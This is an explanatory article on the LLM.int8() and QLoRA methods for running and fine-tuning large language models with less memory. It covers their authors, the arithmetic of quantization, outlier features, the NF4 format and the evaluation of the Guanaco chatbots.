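# Luke Zettlemoyer and efficient fine-tuning: LLM.int8() and QLoRA

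## The authors and the memory problem they worked on

LLM.int8() and QLoRA are two methods for using large language models, the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT, on cheaper hardware. *LLM.int8()* (Dettmers, Lewis and colleagues, 2022) halved the memory needed to run such a model, and in tests, models with up to 175 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) performed as well as before. *QLoRA* (Dettmers, Pagnoni and colleagues, 2023) made it possible to fine-tune, or further train, a 65-billion-parameter model on a single 48 GB graphics card, when this ordinarily took more than 780 GB of memory.

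### The authors

Luke Zettlemoyer is a co-author of both papers. According to his University of Washington page, he is a professor in the Paul G. Allen School of Computer Science & Engineering and a senior research director at Meta. His field is natural language processing, the study of how computers can handle human language, and much of his work there concerns meaning, particularly how to turn a sentence into something a program can act on. The Allen School (2025) reported that an older paper of his on this problem received a test-of-time award at the 2025 meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), the field's main scholarly society. Zhao (2024), in *ACL 2024 Election Results*, announced Zettlemoyer's election as the society's vice-president-elect, with a term starting in January 2025.

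Saving memory is more Tim Dettmers's subject than Zettlemoyer's. Dettmers is first author of both papers and worked on them as Zettlemoyer's doctoral student. His thesis, *Accessible Foundation Models* (Dettmers, 2024), came out of this work and has a chapter on each method. Zettlemoyer chaired the thesis committee, and Dettmers thanks him in the acknowledgements for his support and for "the sheer freedom that you gave me". Zettlemoyer seems to have left the direction of the research largely to Dettmers, though nobody outside the group can divide the credit exactly.

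The other authors also contributed substantially. Dettmers did most of the LLM.int8() research as a visitor at Facebook AI Research, Meta's laboratory, where his co-author Mike Lewis worked and Zettlemoyer had a second affiliation. Another co-author, Younes Belkada, worked at Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models and maintains a widely used software library for running them. On QLoRA, Dettmers and Artidoro Pagnoni share first authorship, Ari Holtzman is third and Zettlemoyer is last. Zettlemoyer lists the other three among his doctoral students.

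Dettmers also created bitsandbytes, the free software library that contains both methods. Interconnects describes him in *Interviewing Tim Dettmers on open-source AI* as the lead developer behind most of the open-source tools for quantization, the compression technique both papers depend on. According to *Fellows Community*, a directory of research fellows by the nonprofit Schmidt Sciences, he now teaches at Carnegie Mellon University as an assistant professor and also works as a research scientist at the Allen Institute for AI.

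### Zettlemoyer on openness

Dettmers argues at length in the thesis that more people should be able to use the best models. Zettlemoyer has said less about this publicly. In October 2023, five months after the QLoRA paper, he gave an interview to TWIML AI, a machine-learning podcast. The notes to the episode, *Scaling Multi-Modal Generative AI with Luke Zettlemoyer* (2023), list "the significance of open source and open science" among the topics but don't include his arguments. Most of the conversation was about models that handle images as well as text, and QLoRA is not among the six papers that accompany the episode.

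In 2025 Zettlemoyer became a senior fellow of AI2050, a Schmidt Sciences programme. According to Schmidt Sciences, he disputes the assumption of today's leading language model developers that one very large model, trained by a central authority on all the available data, will always do best at every task. His current project proposes to break up this "monolith". He expects the result to perform better, specialise more easily, allow more responsible use of data and open up the development process.

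QLoRA serves one kind of openness by helping people change a model that a large company has already built and released. The AI2050 project is concerned with another kind, openness about who gets to build the model. The case for it is partly technical, because much of the argument fails if a single large model always performs best.

Safety training teaches a model to refuse harmful requests. Zettlemoyer does not appear to have taken a public position on people removing it from open models, and neither the interview notes nor the project description mentions the practice. The QLoRA paper, which he co-authored, briefly acknowledges that people can abuse fine-tuning, but his co-authorship is not evidence of a view on the wider dispute.

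### Running a model: 130 GB

A language model consists of its parameters, also called weights, and a fixed procedure for combining them with text. The procedure is mostly matrix multiplication. The software turns the text into lists of numbers, multiplies those by one large grid of weights after another, and predicts the next word. It repeats this process for each new word.

A graphics processing unit (GPU) is good at this because it carries out thousands of multiplications at once, but it is fast only with numbers already in its own card's memory. Fetching the weights from the computer's main memory for every word would make the model much slower, so people who want to run a model first ask whether it fits in the card's memory.

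Whether it fits is a matter of simple arithmetic. Computer memory comes in bits, each a 0 or a 1, and eight bits make a byte. Developers commonly keep each weight as a 16-bit number, which takes 2 bytes. For a model with 65 billion parameters, the size of the largest model in Meta's original LLaMA family, the weights alone take

65 billion × 2 bytes = 130 GB.

The Nvidia RTX 3090, a good consumer card of the time, had 24 GB of memory, so holding the weights alone would take six of them.

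That is the memory needed for inference, which means running a finished model to get outputs without changing its weights. In the LLM.int8() paper, Dettmers and colleagues list the largest models that various machines could run at 16 bits. A desktop computer with four RTX 3090s could run a 30-billion-parameter model from Meta's OPT family, and a server with eight of them could run the 66-billion-parameter one. The full 175-billion-parameter OPT needed eight data-centre GPUs with 80 GB each. On the free tier of Google's Colab service, with 12 GB, the limit was a 1.3-billion-parameter model.

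### Fine-tuning a model: 780 GB

Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a smaller, chosen dataset. A programmer might fine-tune a general model on Python code to make it better at writing Python. Fine-tuning takes far more memory than inference because the software has to calculate how to change every weight and store extra data for that calculation.

Each training step begins, like inference, with the model making a prediction. The software then measures how wrong the prediction was and works backwards through the layers to compute a gradient for each weight, a number that gives the direction in which to move the weight and how strongly the error responds. An optimizer uses these gradients to adjust the weights. The usual optimizer, Adam, keeps two running averages for every weight, one of its recent gradients and one of their squares, to prevent a single odd example from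 disrupting training.

In their *QLoRA* slides for the 2023 NeurIPS conference, Dettmers, Pagnoni and colleagues count 16 bits per parameter for the weight, 16 for the gradient and 64 for the optimizer's averages. That makes 12 bytes, six times the cost of the weight alone. For the 65-billion-parameter model it comes to this:

| What the GPUs must hold | Bytes per parameter | 65 billion parameters |
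|---|---|---|
| Weights | 2 | 130 GB |
| Gradients | 2 | 130 GB |
| Optimizer state | 8 | 520 GB |
| Total | 12 | 780 GB |

The optimizer's stored values take up two thirds of the total. Holding all of the data would take at least 33 consumer GPUs with 24 GB each. The GPUs also need room for the intermediate results of each step, so QLoRA gives the figure as "more than 780 GB".

Much smaller models had the same problem. At 12 bytes per parameter, a 7-billion-parameter model needs 84 GB, slightly more than an 80 GB data-centre GPU holds. Dettmers estimates that people with consumer cards of 11 to 24 GB could run models of roughly 5 to 10 billion parameters but fine-tune only those of 0.75 to 1.5 billion. (At 12 bytes per parameter, a 24 GB card would fit 2 billion; presumably he leaves space for the intermediate results.) The best open models when he wrote had 70 billion parameters, and servers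 that could handle them started at $150,000.

Dettmers argues that neither a smaller model nor a company's model queried over the internet can fully replace a 70-billion-parameter model on one's own desk. Smaller models, he says, often give much worse results, so findings about them may be of limited use, and sending queries to a company's model does not let anyone adapt it or study it properly. He wants outside researchers to be able to find out how the best models work, when they fail, and whether they leak private or copyrighted text. The argument is strongest for academic researchers, especially doctoral students, who he says mostly need fine-tuning because a model straight from its first training is hard to use for a particular research problem.

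### Training fewer numbers

Gradients and optimizer state take up most of the 780 GB, but only the weights being trained need them. Edward Hu and colleagues introduced low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, in 2021. It saves memory by freezing the whole model and training a small set of extra weights, called adapters.

In an ordinary layer, the computer multiplies an input X by a grid of weights W to get an output Y, so Y = XW. With LoRA the layer computes

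Y = XW + sXL₁L₂.

W is the original grid, which stays unchanged. Training changes only L₁ and L₂, which make up the adapter. The fixed number s scales the adapter's contribution.

The saving comes from the shapes of L₁ and L₂. If W has h rows and o columns, L₁ has h rows and r columns, and L₂ has r rows and o columns, where r is a small number that the user picks. If h and o are 8,000 and r is 16, W holds 64 million numbers, while L₁ and L₂ hold 128,000 each, or 256,000 together, which is 0.4% of the size of W. Their product L₁L₂ has the same shape as W, so it can adjust any entry in W, but it cannot adjust them all independently. This restriction is called "low-rank". LoRA assumes that adapting a trained model to a new task does not require adjusting every entry independently.

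In practice, people often use adapters about 0.2% of the model's size. For a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA, Dettmers and colleagues report that the adapters take up 26 MB. Gradients and optimizer state shrink accordingly. According to the NeurIPS slides, LoRA reduces the memory needed to fine-tune a 70-billion-parameter model from 840 GB to 154 GB.

That is still far too much for one card, and nearly all of it is the frozen weights. The software never changes these weights, but it still needs W to compute the layer's output and to pass the error signal back through the frozen layers to the adapters. At 2 bytes each, the weights of the 65-billion-parameter model still take 130 GB.

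### Storing numbers in fewer bits

Quantization reduces the memory needed for the weights themselves by storing them in fewer bits, and therefore less precisely. A 16-bit number can take up to 65,536 values, an 8-bit number 256 and a 4-bit number 16. The 65-billion-parameter model shrinks to 65 GB at 8 bits and about 33 GB at 4 bits, not counting some small overheads.

Dettmers and colleagues illustrate the procedure with a toy 2-bit format. Two bits allow four levels, which they set at −1.0, 0.3, 0.5 and 1.0. To store the numbers 10, −3, 5 and 4:

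1. Divide all of them by the largest absolute value, 10. This gives 1, −0.3, 0.5 and 0.4.
2. Move each one to a nearest level, which gives 1.0, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.5.
3. Store only the position of each level in the list. Counting from zero, these are 3, 1, 2 and 2. Keep the 10 as well.
4. To get the numbers back, look up the levels and multiply by 10. The result is 10, 3, 5 and 5.

The 10 is the quantization constant, the scaling factor used to convert a group of quantized numbers back to their original scale. Two of the four numbers came back wrong, including −3, which became +3 because the toy format has no level between −1.0 and 0.3. Real formats have more levels, but where they are placed still matters, most of all when there are only 16.

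Ordinary training works poorly on weights rounded this way. Each step changes a weight by a tiny amount, usually much less than the gap between two levels, so most of the changes would be lost to rounding. QLoRA notes that existing quantization methods worked for inference but broke down during training. LoRA avoids the problem because its frozen weights never have to change. QLoRA therefore stores the frozen weights in 4 bits and trains the adapters in 16.

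Building on quantized weights required quantization to work on large models, though, and in 2022 that was in doubt. Researchers had mostly tested 8-bit methods on models with fewer than 350 million parameters. The toy example hints at what could go wrong with larger ones. If the 10 is replaced with 1,000, then −3, 5 and 4 all shrink to almost zero, map to the level 0.3, and come back as 300. One extreme value erases the differences between the other values in its group, and large language models turned out to produce extreme values all the time.

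## How LLM.int8() runs a model in half the memory

LLM.int8() stores most of a model's weights as 8-bit integers, which take 1 byte each instead of 2. It also does most of the multiplication in 8 bits, so it must quantize each layer's inputs as well as its weights. The inputs are harder to quantize because they contain the extreme values that large language models produce. The developers of GLM-130B, a large model from 2022, avoided this problem by storing weights in 8 bits but multiplying in 16. Dettmers and colleagues kept the 8-bit multiplication, which GPUs could already do about twice as fast as 16-bit when the matrices were large.

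### Absmax quantization

The usual way to turn 16-bit numbers into 8-bit integers is absmax (absolute maximum) quantization. It follows the same steps as the toy 2-bit format, but its levels are the whole numbers from −127 to 127:

X₈ = round(127 × X / max|X|).

Here the quantization constant is the scale, 127 / max|X|, and the software divides by it to recover the values.

Suppose a layer's input includes the row (0.5, −1.2, 0.8, 60). The 60 sets the scale at 127/60, or about 2.12.

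| Original | Scaled | Rounded | Recovered | Recovered with the 60 set aside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.06 | 1 | 0.47 | 0.501 |
| −1.2 | −2.54 | −3 | −1.42 | −1.200 |
| 0.8 | 1.69 | 2 | 0.94 | 0.803 |
| 60 | 127 | 127 | 60 | (stays in 16 bits) |

With the 60 in the group, neighbouring levels are 0.47 apart. Two of the small values are recovered with an 18% error, and anything below about 0.24 would become zero. Without the 60, the levels are less than 0.01 apart, and every small value is recovered to within 0.5%.

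### Vector-wise quantization

The first part of LLM.int8(), vector-wise quantization, limits the damage by using many constants for each matrix instead of one.

Each row of the input matrix X is a list of numbers representing one token (a word or piece of a word), and each column is one position in that list, called a dimension. The GPU computes each number of the output by multiplying a row of X by a column of the weights W, entry by entry, and adding the products. Because each output number uses only one row and one column, each row of X can have its own constant a, and each column of W its own constant b. The GPU adds the integer products, then divides the total by a × b.

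An outlier now harms only its own row, but the outliers in large language models sit in the same few columns of X, and most rows still contain one. Giving each column of X its own constant would isolate the outliers, but then every product in the sum would have a different scale, and the GPU could no longer add the integers first and rescale once at the end.

### Mixed-precision decomposition

The second part takes the troublesome columns out. For each input matrix, the software finds every dimension that holds at least one value of magnitude 6 or more. It multiplies those dimensions by the matching rows of W in 16 bits, multiplies everything else in 8 bits, and adds the two results:

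Y ≈ Σ (outlier dimensions) XW + 1/(ab) × Σ (other dimensions) X₈W₈.

Multiplying the same row by a column of weights (0.2, 0.5, −0.3, 0.1) gives exactly 5.26. Vector-wise quantization alone gives 5.01. With decomposition, the GPU computes 60 × 0.1 = 6 in 16 bits and gets −0.74 from the other three products in 8 bits, for a total of 5.26.

Dettmers and colleagues set the threshold at 6 because this nearly eliminated the loss of accuracy. More than 99.9% of the values are still multiplied in 8-bit, and models of up to 13 billion parameters had at most seven outlier dimensions, so the extra memory is about 0.1%. The method shrank BLOOM-176B, an open model from 2022, by a factor of 1.96. A user can load an existing 16-bit model, convert it and run it without further training.

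### The outlier study

The method depends on outliers being few and staying in the same places. To check this, Dettmers and colleagues examined ten models with between 117 million and 13 billion parameters. The models came from OpenAI, Meta and the research group EleutherAI. Their developers had used three software frameworks, so a bug in one framework could not explain the pattern. The researchers counted a dimension as an outlier feature if it reached a magnitude of 6 in at least a quarter of the layers and for at least 6% of the tokens. Ordinary values mostly lie between −3.5 and 3.5, while the most common outlier in the 13-billion-parameter model had a median of −58.

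A 6.7-billion-parameter model produced about 150,000 outlier values in a sequence of 2,048 tokens, all in only 6 dimensions. These outliers could not simply be discarded. When the researchers set the outlier dimensions to zero, perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, rose by 600 to 1,000%. Zeroing the same number of random dimensions raised it by 0.1%. Removing the outliers also reduced the largest weight in attention, the mechanism that determines how much each token draws on the others, from an average of about 40% to about 20%.

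Outlier features seem to appear suddenly as models grow. They affected 62% of layers and 28% of tokens in a 6-billion-parameter model, but 100% of layers and 75% of tokens in a 6.7-billion-parameter model. Dettmers and colleagues found that the outliers increase smoothly as perplexity falls. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, with lower scores being better, and it depends on the amount and quality of the training data as well as the model's size. OpenAI's GPT-2 with 1.5 billion parameters had a perplexity of 21.0 and two outlier features, while a slightly smaller Meta model had a perplexity of 15.9 and four outlier features.

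The evidence for a jump at 6.7 billion parameters is also weaker than it looks. The 6-billion-parameter model was EleutherAI's GPT-J and the 6.7-billion-parameter one was Meta's, so they differed in more than size. Meta's series had no model between 2.7 and 6.7 billion parameters.

### Accuracy

The main test compared perplexities on C4, a large collection of web text. Lower is better.

| Method | 125M | 1.3B | 2.7B | 6.7B | 13B |
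|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full precision (32-bit) | 25.65 | 15.91 | 14.43 | 13.30 | 12.45 |
| 8-bit absmax | 87.76 | 16.55 | 15.11 | 14.59 | 19.08 |
| 8-bit zeropoint | 56.66 | 16.24 | 14.76 | 13.49 | 13.94 |
| 8-bit absmax, vector-wise | 35.84 | 16.82 | 14.98 | 14.13 | 16.48 |
| LLM.int8() | 25.83 | 15.93 | 14.44 | 13.24 | 12.45 |

With plain absmax quantization, the 13-billion-parameter model predicts text worse than the 1.3-billion-parameter one. Zeropoint quantization does better because it shifts the range as well as scaling it. Most outlier dimensions are entirely positive or entirely negative, so absmax leaves many of its levels for the opposite sign unused.

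Decomposition accounts for nearly all of the recovery in the largest model. A version with decomposition but constants only for the rows scored 12.46 at 13 billion parameters, almost the same as the full method. It did worse than the full method at 125 million parameters, scoring 30.76, because vector-wise constants mattered more at that size.

The perplexity tests stopped at 13 billion parameters. The evidence at 175 billion parameters comes from testing Meta's OPT models on four standard tasks, such as choosing the sensible ending to a short passage. LLM.int8() matched the accuracy of the 16-bit versions at every size tested, while vector-wise quantization alone fell to the level of guessing. This is better evidence of no loss on these tasks than of no loss at all, but the perplexity result at 13 billion parameters makes a large hidden loss unlikely.

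### Memory and speed

Halving the memory changed which models fit on which machines:

| Machine | Largest model at 16 bits | Largest model at 8 bits |
|---|---|---|
| 8 data-centre GPUs, 40 GB each | OPT-66B | OPT-175B |
| 8 RTX 3090s, 24 GB each | OPT-66B | OPT-175B |
| 4 RTX 3090s, 24 GB each | OPT-30B | OPT-66B |
| Colab, paid (15 GB) | GPT-J-6B | OPT-13B |
| Colab, free (12 GB) | GPT-2 1.3B | T5-11B |

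Eight RTX 3090s have 192 GB of memory in total. OPT-175B takes about 175 GB at 1 byte per parameter, so it fits with about 17 GB left over.

The method made small models slower, because quantizing the inputs, separating out the outliers and converting the results back all take time. In a benchmark of one large layer, it ran at 0.64 times the 16-bit speed for a 2.7-billion-parameter model, 0.86 times for 6.7 billion, 1.22 times for 13 billion and 1.81 times for 175 billion. Dettmers and colleagues describe the slowdown as a problem below 6.7 billion parameters, though the benchmark also shows it at that size. They argue that the slowdown matters little because models that small fit on most GPUs anyway.

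For whole models, the speed gain mostly disappears. BLOOM-176B took 239 milliseconds per token at 16 bits on eight 80 GB GPUs, and 253 with LLM.int8() on the same machine. But the 8-bit version also ran on three of those GPUs, at 247 milliseconds, so the practical benefit was needing five fewer GPUs.

Dettmers and colleagues tested only 8-bit integers, since no GPU then supported 8-bit floating-point numbers, and they warned that models above 175 billion parameters might behave differently. They left the attention calculation itself in higher precision because it has no weights to shrink. They designed the method for inference. In early training experiments, moving attention to 8 bits raised a small model's perplexity from 16.74 to 24.33 in one configuration.

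### Do outliers come with scale?

Ahmadian, Dash and colleagues tested whether outliers are an unavoidable result of making models bigger, which would mean that every large model needs something like decomposition. For *Intriguing Properties of Quantization at Scale* (2023), they trained the same design from scratch with different settings at the AI company Cohere.

In 6-billion-parameter models, the training settings affected how much accuracy was lost in 8-bit. Weight decay, which shrinks the weights slightly at every training step, reduced the loss to 0.09% when strong, compared with 1.36% when weak. Capping the size of updates also helped, as did training in bf16, a 16-bit format that covers a wider range of magnitudes than the older fp16. With the best settings, a 52-billion-parameter model lost less than 0.3% on average across eight tasks under vector-wise quantization, with no decomposition.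 On three of those tasks, it lost 0.01%, while OPT-66B had lost about 42%.

This is good evidence that size alone does not make a model hard to quantize. It is weaker evidence about which setting matters most at large sizes, because Ahmadian and colleagues trained the 52-billion-parameter model only with the good recipe and compared the settings on partly trained 6-billion-parameter models. The outlier threshold of 6 was also too high for their models. Even after they consulted Dettmers and his co-authors and adjusted it, the number of outlier dimensions did not clearly predict how much quantization would hurt performance.

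Model design also affects outliers. *Understanding and Minimising Outlier Features in Neural Network Training* (2024) describes a test on a model with 7 billion parameters, just above the supposed cutoff. A redesigned layer kept outliers very low, and the model learned as well as a standard one.

Much of the newer research on outliers concerns a different phenomenon, called "massive activations". The outliers that LLM.int8() deals with occupy the same few dimensions for nearly every token, whereas massive activations occur in only a few tokens, usually including the first, and can reach values in the thousands. They often accompany attention sinks, which are tokens that attract a large share of the attention regardless of their meaning.

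Massive activations can occur in small models too. Mao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models*, found values of about 400 in a Llama model with 1 billion parameters, and traced them to one input dimension of one early layer. Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, trained 7-billion-parameter models and found that the size of the largest activations depended on design and training settings. Adding a second normalization step to each block, which rescales the block's output to a standard size, cut the largest value from 3,818 to 520 and slightly improved perplexity. Turning off weight decay raised the largest value to 12,275, consistent with Ahmadian and colleagues' earlier findings about weight decay and quantization.

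The study closest to the original outliers is *A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks*, by Qiu, Huang and colleagues (2026) on Alibaba's Qwen team. They found fixed-dimension outliers, which they call "residual sinks", in four recent large models, including DeepSeek-V3 and OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS. GPT-OSS has them even though it has no massive activations. They attribute the outliers to normalization, which divides all of a token's values by their overall size, so a model can shrink the other values by making one huge. In their 2-billion-parameter test models, capping values at 100 made training fail. When they added a small component that rescaled values directly, the largest value fell from 2,800 to 430 and the model improved slightly.

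Qiu and colleagues found that replacing normalization with a simpler function badly hurt their models, whereas Sun and colleagues found that a similar replacement did no such harm. The original idea that outliers grow as models get better has some support. In a comparison of three vision-language models, *S2D* (2026) links longer training to more severe outliers. But when Sun and colleagues doubled the training data, their model predicted text better and its largest value fell by half.

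The threshold at 6.7 billion parameters seems specific to the models available in 2022. Outliers remain common because most developers still use designs and training recipes that produce them. LLM.int8() doesn't depend on this threshold, since it only needs the outliers to be confined to a few dimensions.

### 8-bit inference now

Most companies that serve models to many users now have other options. SmoothQuant, also from 2022, avoids a separate 16-bit calculation. It divides an outlier column of the inputs by a factor and multiplies the matching row of weights by the same factor, which leaves the product unchanged but makes the inputs easier to quantize. *INT8 W8A8*, a guide for vLLM, a popular program for serving models, gives a recipe that combines SmoothQuant with GPTQ, which rounds weights to limit the error in each layer's output. Unlike LLM.int8(), this recipe needs sample text to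 set the scales, and the guide suggests starting with 512 examples.

Newer GPUs also support FP8, the 8-bit floating-point format that Dettmers and colleagues expected to work better than integers. One common version uses 1 bit for the sign, 4 for the exponent and 3 for the fraction. The values it can represent are close together near zero and further apart for large numbers, so an outlier reduces the precision of the other values less. Written directly in this format, the row (0.5, −1.2, 0.8, 60) becomes (0.5, −1.25, 0.8125, 60). The small values are off by up to 4%, which is worse than with decomposition but much better than the 18% from absmax, and the 60 needs no separate handling.

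Accuracy is good with either format. *Twice as Fast, Until It Isn't* (Kadvani, Faujdar and Tallam, 2026) collects published results for models of 9 to 20 billion parameters. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, every 8-bit version scored within 0.77 points of its 16-bit original.

Hardware support increasingly favours FP8. *Spec Sheets Are Not Kernels* (Chen, 2026) reports that Nvidia's H200 and B200 GPUs have the same peak speed for 8-bit integers as for FP8, but that on the newer B300, integers run at about a thirtieth of the FP8 rate. vLLM's standard integer code does not run on the B200 or B300, so a model quantized to 8-bit integers loads normally but fails when it starts to process text.

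Hugging Face's *Bitsandbytes documentation* still lists LLM.int8() as one of the three main features, and the default threshold is still 6. The method remains convenient for trying a large model on your own GPU because it doesn't need sample text or a specially prepared copy of the model.

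## How QLoRA fine-tunes a large model on one GPU

LLM.int8() has to handle outliers because it quantizes a layer's inputs as well as its weights, whereas QLoRA quantizes only the weights. QLoRA keeps the inputs and does all the multiplication in 16 bits, which gives up the speed of 8-bit arithmetic but lets the weights shrink to 4 bits.

### One training step

Suppose someone is fine-tuning the 65-billion-parameter LLaMA on example conversations. The weights W sit in the GPU's memory in 4 bits and never change. Each layer also has an adapter, the pair of small matrices L₁ and L₂, in 16 bits. One step goes like this:

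1. The software passes some examples through the layers. At each layer it expands W into a temporary 16-bit copy, multiplies the input by it, and adds the adapter's contribution.
2. It measures the error in the model's predictions.
3. It works backwards through the layers, expanding each W again, and computes gradients for L₁ and L₂ but none for W.
4. The optimizer uses those gradients to adjust L₁ and L₂.

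Because the expanded copies are temporary, only a small part of the model takes up 2 bytes per weight at any moment. The adapters are trained with the rounded weights in place, so they can learn to compensate for some of the rounding error. Dettmers and colleagues think this is why fine-tuning recovers the accuracy lost by storing the weights in 4 bits.

Freezing W also reduces computation. *LoRA Without Regret*, a September 2025 article by the AI company Thinking Machines, counts the operations. For an N × N grid of weights, full fine-tuning needs N² multiplications per token to compute the output, N² to pass the error back and N² to compute the gradient of W. LoRA replaces the last N² with a few much smaller multiplications, for a total of 2N² + 6Nr, where r is the adapter's rank. With N at 8,000 and r at 16, that is 67% of the multiplications in full fine-tuning. QLoRA saves less than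 this because it also has to expand the weights.

### The NF4 format

A trained model's weights mostly follow a normal distribution, or bell curve, centred on zero. Dettmers and colleagues checked this on the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA, where 7.5% of the model's units failed a standard test for normality, compared with the 5% expected to fail by chance. Evenly spaced levels represent such weights poorly, because most weights would fall on the few levels near zero.

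Their format, 4-bit NormalFloat or NF4, puts its 16 levels at quantiles of the normal distribution, the points that divide it into slices of equal probability. These lie close together near zero and further apart towards the ends. Yoshida (2023), in *NF4 Isn't Information Theoretically Optimal (and that's Good)*, sets out how the software computes them:

1. Take 8 evenly spaced probabilities from 0.0323 to 0.5, and 9 from 0.5 to 0.9677.
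2. For each one, find the point on the standard normal curve that has that share of the distribution below it. The points run from −1.848 to 1.848, and 0.5 gives exactly 0 in both groups.
3. Drop one of the two zeros, which leaves 16 values.
4. Divide them all by 1.848, so that they run from −1 to 1.

The second probability, for example, is 0.0991. Its point on the curve is −1.287, and dividing by 1.848 gives −0.696. To three decimals, the full set is:

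−1, −0.696, −0.525, −0.395, −0.284, −0.185, −0.091, 0, 0.080, 0.161, 0.246, 0.338, 0.441, 0.563, 0.723, 1.

The probabilities cannot start at 0 and end at 1, because a normal curve extends infinitely in both directions. Cook (2026), in *Gaussian distributed weights for LLMs*, recomputed the levels and called the value 0.9677 a mystery. It is 1 minus the average of 1/32 and 1/30, according to Yoshida's account of the code.

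NF4 includes an exact zero so that it can represent padding and other zero values without error. A symmetric set of 16 levels would not include zero, so NF4 has seven negative levels and eight positive ones.

The software stores weights by the same steps as in the toy 2-bit format. Suppose a group includes 0.08, −0.03, 0.012 and 0, and 0.08 is the largest. Dividing by 0.08 gives 1, −0.375, 0.15 and 0. The nearest levels are 1, −0.395, 0.161 and 0, so the weights come back as 0.08, −0.0316, 0.0129 and 0. The second and third weights are off by about 5% and 7%, but NF4 still did better than the alternatives. Across models of 125 million to 13 billion parameters, mean perplexity was 27.41 with NF4, 29.48 and 31.07 with two kinds of 4-bit floating-point number, and 34.34 with 4-bit integers.

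Dettmers and colleagues also describe NF4 as "information-theoretically optimal" for normally distributed weights, reasoning that each level gets an equal share of them. Yoshida showed that the shares are unequal, because dividing each group of weights by its own largest value changes their distribution by an amount that depends on the group's size. In the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA, the shares ranged from 2% to 9%, whereas equal shares would be 6.25%.

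But when Yoshida built formats that used every level equally, they performed badly. Another design, which minimised the average rounding error, usually beat NF4 with groups of 4,096 weights but had no consistent advantage with groups of 64, the size QLoRA uses. So NF4 works well even though the theoretical claim about it is wrong. Other formats may still improve on it slightly. *Learning from Students* examines 30 networks and finds that the weights in most of them follow a Student's t-distribution, which has more extreme values than a normal one. A format with levels matched to that distribution raised the average accuracy of a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 by 0.76% over NF4.

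### Fitting 65 billion parameters into 48 GB

QLoRA gives each block of 64 weights its own quantization constant to limit the error caused by unusually large weights. At 32 bits each, the constants add 32/64 = 0.5 bits per parameter, or about 4 GB for the 65-billion-parameter model.

Double quantization shrinks the constants by quantizing them as well. The software takes 256 of them at a time, subtracts their mean (they are all positive, and centring them on zero makes use of the negative levels too), and stores each in 8 bits. Every group of 256 then needs one 32-bit constant of its own. The cost per parameter falls to

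8/64 + 32/(64 × 256) = 0.125 + 0.002 = 0.127 bits.

| Storage | Bits per parameter | 65 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 16 | 130 GB |
| NF4, 32-bit constants | 4.5 | 36.6 GB |
| NF4, double quantization | 4.127 | 33.5 GB |

The 3 GB saving is small compared with the first 93 GB, but it can be enough to make a model fit on a particular GPU.

Real models take more memory than 4.127 bits per parameter. Dettmers and colleagues list their finished 65-billion-parameter model at 41 GB. The adapters account for little of the difference. Even without them, the 4-bit version of the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA takes 5,048 MB, compared with about 3.6 GB at 4.127 bits per parameter. Presumably some parts of the model stay in higher precision.

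The rest of the GPU's memory has to hold the adapters, their optimizer state and the intermediate results of each training step. In the 7-billion-parameter model, the adapters take 26 MB, while the intermediate gradients for a single example take 567 MB. Gradient checkpointing cuts the latter to an average of 18 MB by recalculating intermediate results during the backward pass instead of storing them all.

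Adapters use so little memory that QLoRA can attach them to every linear layer. The usual practice was to attach them to only two of the weight matrices in each attention layer. Dettmers and colleagues could not match full fine-tuning on the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA with that set-up, but they could with adapters on every linear layer. Varying the adapters' rank from 8 to 256 made no visible difference.

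With gradient checkpointing, memory use jumps when the model processes a long example, and a single jump past the card's limit crashes the run. Paged optimizers guard against this by using a feature of Nvidia's software that moves the optimizer state to the computer's main memory when the GPU runs out of room, and back when the optimizer needs it. The 33-billion-parameter model does not quite fit on a 24 GB card without paging. On a 48 GB card, the 65-billion-parameter model trained as fast with paged optimizers as with ordinary ones when processing 16 examples at a time. Dettmers and colleagues did not measure how much paging slows training when long examples are common.

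### Accuracy after fine-tuning

A comparison with full fine-tuning was practical only for smaller models, so Dettmers and colleagues used Google's T5 family. They trained the models to follow written instructions and scored the answers by how closely they overlapped with reference answers, with higher scores being better.

| Method | 80M | 250M | 780M | 3B | 11B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning, 16-bit | 40.1 | 42.1 | 48.0 | 54.3 | 62.0 |
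| LoRA, 16-bit | 40.5 | 42.6 | 47.1 | 55.4 | 60.7 |
| QLoRA, NF4 | 40.4 | 42.7 | 47.7 | 55.3 | 60.9 |

QLoRA performs about as well as full fine-tuning on models with up to 3 billion parameters, but at 11 billion it scores 1.1 points lower. The 4-bit weights probably don't explain the gap, since 16-bit LoRA scores 1.3 points below full fine-tuning, and the comparison relies on one score that the team did not replicate. Still, QLoRA did worse at the largest size at which they compared it with full fine-tuning.

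For larger models, they compared QLoRA with 16-bit LoRA. They fine-tuned LLaMA models of 7, 13, 33 and 65 billion parameters on two instruction datasets and tested them on MMLU, a multiple-choice test. Mean accuracy was 53.1% with NF4, 53.0% with 16-bit and 52.2% with ordinary 4-bit floats. (The eight published scores for each method average 53.0% for both NF4 and 16-bit.) Individual results differed more. On one dataset, NF4 was 1.3 points worse than 16-bit at 33 billion parameters and 1.4 points better at 65 billion, which looks like noise.

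The paper's main claim is that QLoRA can fine-tune a 65-billion-parameter model while preserving full 16-bit performance. This combines the findings that QLoRA matches LoRA up to 65 billion parameters and that LoRA matches full fine-tuning up to 7 billion. Dettmers and colleagues acknowledge that they did not establish that QLoRA matches full fine-tuning at 33 or 65 billion, because of the cost.

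### Guanaco

They also used QLoRA to turn LLaMA into a family of chatbots called Guanaco. The training data was small, 9,209 examples from OASST1, a crowd-sourced collection of conversations. The 65-billion-parameter version took 24 hours on one professional GPU, and the 33-billion-parameter version less than 12 hours on a consumer card. The larger one, they reported, reached 99.3% of ChatGPT's performance. (ChatGPT here means GPT-3.5 Turbo.)

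The 99.3% figure is the ratio of Guanaco's score to ChatGPT's on 80 prompts, with GPT-4 scoring each chatbot's answers out of ten. The 95% confidence interval is 4.4 points either way, so Guanaco could be somewhat worse or somewhat better than ChatGPT. GPT-4 also gave higher scores to whichever answer came first. Guanaco got 101.9% of ChatGPT's score when its answers came first and 96.7% when they came second, and 99.3% is the average.

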